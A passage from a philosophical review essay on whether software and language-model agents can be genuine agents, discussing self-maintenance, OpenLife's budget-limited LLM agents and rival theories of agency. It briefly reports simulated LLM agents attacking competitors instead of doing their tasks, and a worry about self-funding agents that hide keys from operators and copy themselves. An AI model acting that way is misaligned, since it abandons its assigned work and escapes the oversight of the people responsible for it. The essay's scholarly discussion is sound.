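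The charge works by simple subtraction. Each step removes 10,000 lamports, the smallest unit of Solana's currency, from the agent's account. If b is the balance after n steps of the longest test, then

b = 12,000,000 − 10,000n

The blockchain rejects any further step once an agent's balance falls to 10,000,000 lamports. The test ended after 168 steps with 10,320,000 lamports left, enough for about 32 more steps. Suzuki drained another agent's account below the limit and confirmed that the blockchain rejected its next step. The operator supplied the money, which was test currency with no value, and the agents could not earn more.

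The equation includes the number of steps the network takes but not what it does in them, so a network that behaved brilliantly would run out of money at the same moment as one that behaved at random. The agent therefore cannot succeed or fail at keeping itself going, and the feedback that Barandiaran and colleagues asked for is missing. The charge is also the opposite of precariousness, because a cell decays when it stops working, whereas this agent loses money only when it takes a step. It could be inactive for a year and lose nothing. If the money did run out, anyone could add more.

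Suzuki reaches much the same conclusion. He argues that a norm is the agent's own only if the agent produces the organization whose survival sets that norm, so a stopping rule wired in from outside does not meet the condition.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to connecting behaviour with survival. Six agents based on language models ran for about twelve weeks with internet access and no assigned task. Each agent has a budget that pays for its use of the language model, and it counts as dead when the money runs out. A timer wakes the agent. The language model then reads files about the agent's memories, policies and identity, acts, and rewrites the files for the next waking. After about ten weeks, the main part of one agent's memory contained 2,690 items with 10,210 links between them.

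These agents' actions affect how long they can run. Early in the project, a timer woke one agent every five minutes, and the overnight wakings used up most of its daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. As their budgets fell, the agents changed strategy, for example by posting less and trying to write things that only they could produce. Masumori and colleagues also report that an agent's own activity brought in income for the first time.

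The files and the wakings sustain each other to some extent, because the language model reads what it wrote earlier and writes what it will read later. But the files do not fade between wakings, and neither they nor the wakings maintain the language model. People also opened the agents' accounts and repaired failures. Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have created life or full autonomy.

In an earlier simulation, Masumori and Ikegami found that language-model agents facing scarcity sometimes attacked competitors instead of carrying out their tasks. In Barandiaran and Egbert's terms, these programs seem to follow a norm of survival without establishing one. They behave as if they had to survive, but their organization does not create that need. The behaviour could still be dangerous to people.

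### Whether paying is self-maintenance

Whether a system meets the criteria depends on what the payment does for it. When a person eats, for example, the body uses the food to rebuild the tissues that allow it to move, digest and eat again. The payment itself does not disqualify these programs, since people also buy their food, and a kitten gets warm by crying for its mother. Nor does the fact that designers set up the arrangement, since a protocell that chemists had built from scratch would still have needs of its own.

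The network's payments to keep running only resemble self-maintenance, because Suzuki's charge buys nothing that the network needs. The operator separately runs the computer and provides the money for transaction fees, so the network could run just as well if its designer had left the charge out. A cell, by contrast, needs food, and nobody can remove that need by changing a rule.

A program that earned enough to rent its own computer would be harder to classify. It would really need electricity and hardware. Its earning, paying and running would depend on one another, and all three would stop if any one failed for long enough. Read literally, the 2009 definition of an autonomous system might cover such a program, though it arguably covers a pendulum clock too.

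Closure of constraints is more demanding, because the program would have to help produce the structures that steer its activity, such as the chips and the stored parameters. The rent it paid would help a data centre replace worn-out chips, but only indirectly. Montévil and Mossio's test rules out indirect dependence, but they could not justify that rule. We can say only that such a program would maintain its own running, because the existing criteria do not settle whether it would maintain itself.

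Suzuki worries that an agent that earned money, kept its key out of its operator's reach and copied itself would be very hard for any one person to stop. He argues that developers should first build a way for a group of people to pause such agents.

### Whether an agent needs a stake in its own survival

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) think it unlikely that machines will ever have agency of their own. They argue that an artificial system could not maintain or reproduce itself, or make its own hardware. They also hold that every organism comes from an earlier organism, and that what an organism does is inseparable from its materials, whereas software is independent of its hardware. In their view, a machine that appears to act is expressing the agency of the people who made it.

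Their point about self-maintenance agrees with the 2009 definition, but their other points go well beyond it. A protocell made by chemists would have no parent, and Barandiaran and colleagues deny that an agent has to be alive. Software is separate from hardware in present computers, but that does not rule out building a machine whose activity renews its own material.

Kiverstein and colleagues offer a more practical reason for wanting machines with needs of their own. An organism's needs make some features of its surroundings relevant and others not, and the group wrote in 2022 that engineers had found it hard to give machines this sensitivity to context. Language models have weakened that argument. Barandiaran and Almendros report that the models passed common-sense tests that researchers had designed to be especially hard for them. The models seem to have learned what is relevant from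 texts by people who did have needs. So a machine can behave sensibly without needs of its own, though this does not show that anything matters to it.

Other accounts define agency by learning and the pursuit of goals, with no reference to self-maintenance. For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, an agent's actions and goals always depend on the history available to it, a repertoire it can adapt, and its environment, all of which change as the agent acts and forms new goals. The programs in OpenLife seem plausibly to meet this definition, since they store memories and change their strategies. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) defines agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals. Ferreira accepts that a program that learns a game by playing against itself can be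 an autonomous agent. In his view, this depends on whether someone holds an authority they can revoke over the system, not on where its goals came from.

Barandiaran and Almendros object to Luciano Floridi's very broad account of agency on the ground that not every output of a system is an action. Reaching for a bicycle is different from being blown towards it by the wind. The objection has less force against accounts based on learning, because adjusting behaviour to reach a goal is also different from being blown along. But those accounts leave out whether reaching the goal makes any difference to the system. The game-playing program adjusts its moves to win, but losing has no consequence for it beyond the game.

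Barandiaran and colleagues said in 2009 that they did not expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the word "agent". The choice between these accounts depends partly on what we want to know. A regulator who needs to predict whether a program will keep pursuing a goal when people try to stop it should measure its persistence and independence. The regulator could not learn from those measurements whether switching the program off would be bad for it. For that question, self-maintenance seems the better place to start.

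## Whether agency lies in the system or in our description of it

We can use self-maintenance to judge whether switching a program off would be bad for it only if there is a fact about this to discover. Barandiaran and colleagues think there is. They call systems that meet their conditions "genuine" agents and say the mutual dependence of processes provides an "objective criterion" for picking out an individual. On their view, bacteria were agents for billions of years before anyone described them.

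Barandiaran has since defended a stronger version of this claim in terms of emergence. He says reductionists treat a word like "organism" either as shorthand for a long physical description, as "a dozen" is for twelve things, or as a name for something that doesn't exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released. He rejects both options and argues that agency emerges from matter and deserves "a proper level of existence". To explain emergence, he draws on the philosopher C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1925 that a whole has emergent properties if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes.

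The autonomy account probably doesn't need anything so strong. In the one-reaction metabolism that Barandiaran and Egbert modelled, the food level below which the cell starves is a fact about the cell, even though anyone who knows the reaction rates can calculate it. The realist only has to claim that the observer makes no difference to whether a network sustains itself or whether its condition influences what it does.

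### Predicting a system by treating it as an agent

McGann raises the alternative that agency is a "purely ascriptional" term, which we apply to systems without naming anything essential about them. The best-known view of this kind starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer's next move, we could take the physical stance and trace the currents through its circuits, or take the design stance and assume it will do what it was designed to do. We could also take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and asking what a good player would do in its position. Usually only the intentional stance gives a prediction in time to be useful.

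On Dennett's view, an agent is anything the intentional stance helps us predict. A person is plainly an agent by this definition, but a rock rolling downhill is not, because saying that it wants to reach the bottom adds nothing to a prediction based on gravity. A thermostat falls somewhere between. Self-maintenance plays no part in the definition. Being an agent therefore depends partly on what a predictor finds useful, though Dennett didn't think this made agency imaginary, since he held that the patterns behind successful predictions are real.

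Simon McGregor took up this approach in 2016. According to Ohmura and colleagues, he criticized the 2009 definition as difficult to formalize and as phenomenological, presumably meaning that it describes what agents are like without giving a theory of them. He proposed interpreting systems from the outside, without modelling what starts an act.

The complaint is partly justified. The 2009 equations leave out the requirement that the whole agent produce the change in its coupling, and the definition doesn't specify how much that change must contribute to self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Egbert had already formalized one condition in 2013, when they calculated how quickly a starving cell's food has to rise. But their calculation covered only a single reaction, which is far from a general test that can be applied to any system.

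Barandiaran and colleagues say that we have to "look inside" a system to judge whether it is an agent, because all three of their conditions concern how the system is organized. Following Marieke Rohde and John Stewart, they hold that judgements based only on behaviour are much less secure than judgements based on the mechanisms that produce it.

If an engineer used a magnet to drag a plastic bead along the exact path of a bacterium swimming towards sugar, "it wants the sugar" would predict both paths equally well. But if the sugar disappeared, the bacterium would eventually starve while the bead would be unaffected, and removing the magnet would stop only the bead. A defender of the intentional stance can fairly reply that these are just further observations of behaviour, and that anyone who had made enough of them would stop attributing desires to the bead. Still, the observations matter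 because of what they reveal about the cause of the movement.

Ohmura and colleagues similarly insist that predicting a system's behavior is different from finding out what causes it. They add that outside observers may disagree because they have different kinds of agency in mind. An observer who only checks whether a system pursues goals may miss that it also switches between goals or generates new ones.

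### Choosing a frame of reference

Looking inside a system doesn't tell us what to look for. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), almost all of them at Google DeepMind, argue from reinforcement learning that someone always has to decide this and that the decision is arbitrary. They adopt the 2009 conditions, add adaptive response as a fourth, and claim that whether a system meets any of the four depends on such a decision.

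| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where to draw the boundary | A person using a stick, which might count as part of the person or of the surroundings |
| Source of action | Which variables to include in a causal model | One set of variables may reveal an agent where another reveals none |
| Normativity | Which goals count as meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C might have exactly that goal |
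| Adaptivity | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs might count as adapting or as never changing |

The argument about goals has a mathematical basis. Suppose that an analyst watches a program and tries to work out which rewards it is pursuing. If its reward at step t is r_t, the total it is trying to maximize is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If every reward is zero, the total is zero whatever the program does, so everything it could do is equally good. The hypothesis that it cares about nothing therefore fits any behaviour at all, and watching for longer will never rule it out. To get a more interesting answer, the analyst has to bring in some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

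Abel and colleagues call the set of four choices a reference frame. They present their case as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of these frames to later work.

The comparison with physics is helpful, but it doesn't support the word "arbitrary". A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train. Once we choose a frame of reference, the speed is a matter of fact. Observers in every frame also agree on whether two trains collide. So we should ask whether anything about an agent is also the same in every frame.

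The conditions a cell needs to survive seem to depend on the system rather than on our description of it. We could describe Barandiaran and Egbert's cell as a seeker of food or as a device for producing waste, and it would still starve below the same level of food. The argument from zero rewards shows that we cannot infer a goal from behaviour alone. The autonomy account does not depend on such an inference, because it derives its norms from what keeps the network going.

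Abel and colleagues could rightly answer that treating survival as a meaningful goal is itself a choice. But it is a choice about what "norm" means, like the chemists' decision to define gold by its atomic number. We make it once, and then we have to find out which systems have norms in that sense.

Abel and colleagues' argument is stronger on the other conditions. An observer of a living system has to choose which processes to list and in how much detail, and the objection that a modeller can rewrite a parameter as a variable raises a similar difficulty for asymmetry. The 2009 definition already allows some relativity of this kind, since it makes a system an agent only for a particular coupling. But they have not shown that every choice of variables is as good as any other. A model that leaves out the sugar inside a cell, for instance, will fail to predict when the pores open.

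### Taking the side of a cell

Cummins accepts the realist claim about autonomy but not about agency. He thinks scientists can establish impartially whether a system is autonomous by checking whether its processes sustain one another. Flames and tornadoes might count as autonomous, and an alien intelligence with no body could probably recognize them as individuals. But in his view, calling something an agent means taking its side and treating some of its relations with its surroundings as good or bad.

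Cummins's main example is the tradition's favourite, the bacterium that swims towards sugar. An engineer could build a machine that worked in the same way, and Cummins finds nothing in the mechanism that requires the word "agent". We use the word because we have adopted the bacterium's perspective, from which sugar is valuable. He suggests that we adopt this perspective easily because we are living things too and recognize our own striving in others.

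We can also view the same activity from the side of more than one possible agent. Cummins gives the example of doubles tennis, where he distinguishes a player's body, the pair, and all four players together. He thinks the body and the pair might each count as an agent, but he sees no way to read the four as one.

Maturana and Varela unexpectedly support him. In their work on autopoiesis, they wrote that purposes belong to our descriptions and that living systems, considered as physical machines, are purposeless. Varela later drew heavily on Jonas, who thought the opposite.

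Cummins doubts that the appeal to mechanisms can settle the matter. Anyone can write down a procedure that generates some phenomenon, but this doesn't show that the procedure corresponds to anything in the world. He also argues that the 2009 account of asymmetry is circular, because it describes a system as able to engage in "some modulations" of its coupling with its environment, and only something that is already an agent can engage in anything.

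The charge of circularity seems to be mostly about wording. We can say that temperature modulates the speed of a reaction without implying that it acts on purpose, and the full definition replaces the suspect phrase with a change in constraints that depends on the system. The doubt about procedures applies to computer simulations, which can't show by themselves that real cells work the same way, but it applies much less to experiments. Alexandre and colleagues, for example, intervened in the mechanism of a real bacterium when they blocked electron transport in *Azospirillum brasilense*.

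Cummins is right that autonomy and agency differ, and Barandiaran and colleagues agree, since a flame might satisfy the autonomy clause of their definition but not the modulation clause. They disagree about whether applying the modulation clause requires sympathy from the observer. A microbiologist with no sympathy for bacteria could still discover that a cell's energy supply affects how it swims. Sympathy seems more relevant to the further judgement that starving is bad for the cell, and it may explain why people looked for agency in bacteria at all.

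### Modelling as the mark of an agent

Other critics accept that agency could be a real feature of systems but want a simpler test for it. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes how the philosopher Samir Okasha arranges concepts of agency on a spectrum. At one end, an action is any internally driven activity, and at the other, it must express a prior mental intention. The concepts in between require some kind of norm, and the 2009 definition is one of them.

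Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, look for a less demanding account. They object that the 2009 conditions still rely on notions such as perception, action and intentionality, and so do not give a fully natural account. This is unfair about perception and action, because Barandiaran and colleagues made the same complaint about the engineers' definitions and mention neither in their own full definition.

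In place of the three conditions, Barzegar and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that processes information, models its environment, and uses the model in its later interactions. The model can be as simple as sorting what the system receives into categories. More complex agents have feedback between their models, and still more complex ones take their own history into account. The most complex agents also model situations that have not happened and use these models to prepare for what might happen.

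A thermostat seems to qualify as an agent at the lowest level, because it sorts temperatures into "too cold" and "warm enough" and switches the heating accordingly. Language models presumably qualify at a much higher level. Barzegar and colleagues suggest that even a system of four electrons could have enough structure to model its environment. They allow that a single electron might in principle be an agent, if it could categorize its surroundings using its position and spin. The autonomy account excludes all of these, because none of them is a network of processes that depend on one another to keep running.

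Cases that the autonomy account includes but the modelling account excludes are harder to find. One candidate is the simple cell whose pump removes sodium at a constant rate. This cell seems to count as an agent under Mossio's version of the autonomy account, but its pump does not sort anything into categories.

The modelling account avoids relying on metabolism and self-maintenance, but it doesn't explain how a model can be wrong, as we normally expect models can be. Barzegar and colleagues require only that the model inform what the system does next, and a thermostat whose sensor reads ten degrees too high meets that requirement. To say that the thermostat has made a mistake, we need a standard from somewhere else, such as the comfort of the people in the room.

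The account also makes agency depend on the observer. Barzegar and colleagues acknowledge that an atom counts as an agent if we regard it as composed of particles, but not if we treat it as a single thing. The account therefore does not settle whether atoms really are agents.

### Statistical boundaries

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, starts from boundaries. Let μ be the state of a system's interior, η the state of the world outside, and b the state of the boundary between them. The boundary is a Markov blanket if

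p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) · p(η | b)

Once we know the state of the boundary, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside, and vice versa.

Suppose the outside, the boundary and the interior can each be only on or off, and the outside is equally likely to be either. The boundary matches the outside 90 per cent of the time, and the interior independently matches the boundary 90 per cent of the time. The interior then matches the outside 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so it carries information about the outside without direct contact. But if we know that the boundary is on, the chance that the interior is on is 90 per cent, whether the outside is on or off.

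The principle then connects this boundary with survival. A living human body is almost always near 37°C, so a body temperature of 20°C is very improbable for one. Statisticians measure how improbable a boundary state is by its surprisal, −ln p(b). If something lasts, it must mostly avoid states that are improbable for the kind of thing it is. A system cannot easily calculate its own surprisal, but there is a related quantity that is never smaller:

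F = −ln p(b) + D

F is the free energy. The system's internal states imply a guess about the outside world, and D measures how far that guess falls short of the best one the boundary would allow. D is never negative. The system can reduce F through perception, by changing its internal states, which improves the guess, or through action, by acting on the world so that the boundary enters a more probable state.

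On a broad reading, the principle applies to any persisting thing with a boundary of this kind. A stone qualifies, because it lasts a long time and the weather affects its inside only through its surface. Many defenders of the principle avoid calling stones agents by reserving the word for systems that also model the consequences of their own actions. The autonomy account instead excludes stones because they don't have to do anything to remain stones.

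A Markov blanket might also miss individuals that the autonomy account accepts. A network of habits can overlap with the body that carries it out, and if the same nerve cells serve both, no set of boundary states will separate them. A blanket also depends on a fixed list of variables, but the variables that matter can change when a cell gains an enzyme for a new food.

The mathematics is more exact than anything in the 2009 paper, but it applies only after someone has chosen the variables. Abel and colleagues mention Markov blankets as one of several ways of specifying a frame. Defining a boundary exactly therefore does not settle whether it belongs to the system or to our description of it.

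### An agent with laws of its own

Ohmura and colleagues want a formal theory in which agency does not depend on an outside interpreter. They start from supervenience, a relation between two levels of description in which nothing can change at the higher level unless something changes at the lower one. The average temperature of a room supervenes on the motions of its molecules. Supervenience makes it hard to see how the higher level could cause anything. If the average cannot change before the motions do, it seems only to accompany them.

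Their solution uses several supervening quantities at once. Imagine a person reaching for a cup of tea, whose posture consists of a set of joint angles, x. From these we can calculate the distance from hand to cup, f₁(x), and the distance from cup to mouth, f₂(x), taking the positions of the cup and the head as given until the hand moves the cup. Both distances depend on the posture. Now add an index, i, that determines which distance the body is trying to reduce to zero:

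- While i = 1, feedback moves the arm until the hand reaches the cup.
- The arm then stops, because f₁ is zero.
- When i changes to 2, the arm has not yet moved, but feedback now starts to bring the cup to the mouth.

The same posture can occur with either value of the index, so the index does not supervene on the posture. The index also changes before the posture does. Ohmura and colleagues argue that a sequence of such indices can follow its own laws, and that these laws could serve as the "I" that starts an act. They say that changes in the index correspond to changes in beliefs and desires.

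This theory is narrower than the autonomy account in one way and broader in another. Ohmura and colleagues are mainly interested in self-determining agents such as humans, and a bacterium probably isn't one, even though it pursues goals and may switch between them. But they deliberately set aside the question of how a system produces its own boundary, so a robot arm whose controller chose between targets by its own rules might satisfy their formalism without maintaining itself. They may welcome this result, because they consider it urgent to work out whether non-living systems can be responsible for what they do.

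The weak point seems to be the claim that the index is independent of the lower level. Something in the body has to store the index, presumably the state of some nerve cells. If we include those cells in the lower level, the index supervenes on that level, and a change in the index is also a change in the cells. The index has its own laws relative to the joint angles, but it is less clear that it has them relative to everything physical in the person. The formalism would then still depend on a choice of description, namely what to include in the lower level.

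### Whether the concept explains anything

Even if agents are real, biologists might have no use for the concept. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, call it a concept without a research programme. They mainly dispute the claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They think these two explanations together leave nothing unexplained. Mechanisms explain how a wound heals, through signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells. Selection explains why the outcome is usually good. Adding that the organism has the goal of healing predicts nothing further, including when healing will go wrong.

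DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that nobody can identify an organism's goals from its behaviour. Most living things reliably end up in contact with the ground, for example, but we do not suppose that this is their goal. For humans and perhaps some other animals, we can appeal to mental representations of goals. For everything else, they think the only testable meaning of "goal" is an outcome that past selection has favoured. They suspect that people who describe simpler organisms as agents are implicitly attributing a psychology to them. People readily see intentions even in a cartoon of moving triangles, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944.

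Another of their arguments applies to the 2009 requirement that the agent as a whole produce its modulations. To test whether something causes an effect, an experimenter has to vary the supposed cause. But nobody can vary a whole cell without varying some part or property of it, so the claim that the whole is the cause seems untestable. Defenders can weaken the requirement so that the part controlling the behaviour need only respond to the condition of the rest of the cell, which an experimenter can test.

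In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error. He agrees that some writers go too far by offering agency as a rival to mechanistic explanation, but he regards agency as a phenomenon that needs explaining, like photosynthesis. Nobody calls photosynthesis an empty concept on the grounds that light absorption and electron transfer fully explain it.

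Selection also leaves further questions open. Knowing that hunger is an adaptation does not tell us how the brain represents it or what a hungry animal will do next. A fox may ignore a hare because it is tired, has cubs to look after, or thinks it would probably fail. Whatever it does, we can say afterwards that its tendency to do so evolved. Ball also points out that molecular biologists already refer to error correction in the copying of DNA, and that errors make sense only if the process is supposed to achieve something. He thinks evolution introduces goals rather than replacing them.

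Ball seems right that natural selection and agency explain different things. But the comparison with photosynthesis is less reassuring, because plant scientists know the steps of photosynthesis in detail and can measure its rate. Ball hopes for a general theory of agency that would explain how organisms prioritize their goals, but this theory is still largely a plan.

The autonomy account is in a better position than the views DiFrisco and Gawne mainly attack, because it explains agency by mechanisms instead of offering agency as a substitute for them. They therefore object to accounts of this family on different grounds, arguing that such accounts describe how a cell keeps itself going and could do so without the word "agency". The history of research on bacterial swimming gives this objection some support. Adler, Alexandre and others found out how metabolism affects swimming by investigating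 receptors and energy, and did not need a definition of agency.

The definition adds a reason to group such findings together. It predicts that self-sustaining processes, control over interactions and norms of success will occur together in bacteria, animals and perhaps networks of habits, because the same kind of organization produces all three. This substantial hypothesis could turn out to be false, and so far researchers in the tradition have tested it mostly in simulations.

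Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether explaining it in terms of goals is helpful. Explanations that refer to goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but they may leave things out. A cell could therefore have goals in the realist's sense even when a biochemist can explain it better by ignoring them.

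### Starting from organization or from behaviour

The autonomy tradition defines an agent by its internal makeup. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda compares this constitutive approach with a dynamical one, which defines an agent by how it pursues its goals.

A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle turns. An amoeba hunts its prey in a similar way, though it has no legs and no brain. According to the dynamical approach, both are agents because each does whatever its goal requires across a wide range of circumstances. A full explanation of what an organism does includes its goal, its repertoire of responses, and its affordances, which are the features of its surroundings that help or hinder it. These terms are defined through one another, and none refers to the organism's internal machinery.

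Fulda compares agency to viscosity, a liquid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk consist of very different molecules, and physicists can explain how each flows without following the molecules one by one. Viscosity is real and depends on what the molecules do, but it is defined without reference to them. Gold, by contrast, is defined by the number of protons in its atoms. Fulda thinks the autonomy tradition has wrongly treated agency like gold. If he is right, Barandiaran and colleagues were mistaken to say that a proper definition of agency must refer to what happens inside the system, and discoveries about mechanisms will not settle some borderline cases.

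He also thinks the constitutive approach gets goals wrong. An animal may try to catch an insect, fail, and survive, so catching the insect was not a condition of the animal's existence. This objection works against the simplest versions of the account, but Barandiaran and colleagues had already allowed that an agent may respond to an imbalance that doesn't directly threaten it, and Barandiaran and Egbert showed how a cell can do better or worse without dying.

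Fulda sees a more serious problem in that the two approaches explain different things. An activity helps keep an organism alive through cause and effect, but from a goal we can also infer what the organism would have done if its first method had failed. The constitutive approach therefore locates agency in the physical world but leaves out what is distinctive about explaining things by goals. The dynamical approach keeps this but doesn't explain what makes it possible.

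Fulda proposes using both in turn. Biologists would first identify agents by how they behave, and then look for the organization that makes this behaviour possible, with closure of constraints as a likely candidate. Physicists treated superconductivity in a similar way. One theory describes the large-scale behaviour of materials that carry current without resistance, and another explains how pairs of electrons produce this behaviour.

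This division of labour is attractive, but the first step may depend on the second. A guided missile also turns left when its target turns left. Fulda denies that missiles are agents because their goals come from their designers, while an organism's goals are its own. But we cannot see that difference in the pattern of pursuit, since two pursuers with the same repertoire could follow the same path for different reasons. To tell them apart, we have to know where their goals come from, and the most direct way to find out is to ask what each needs in order to go on existing. The constitutive approach therefore helps us decide which pursuers are agents, as well as explain how agents work.
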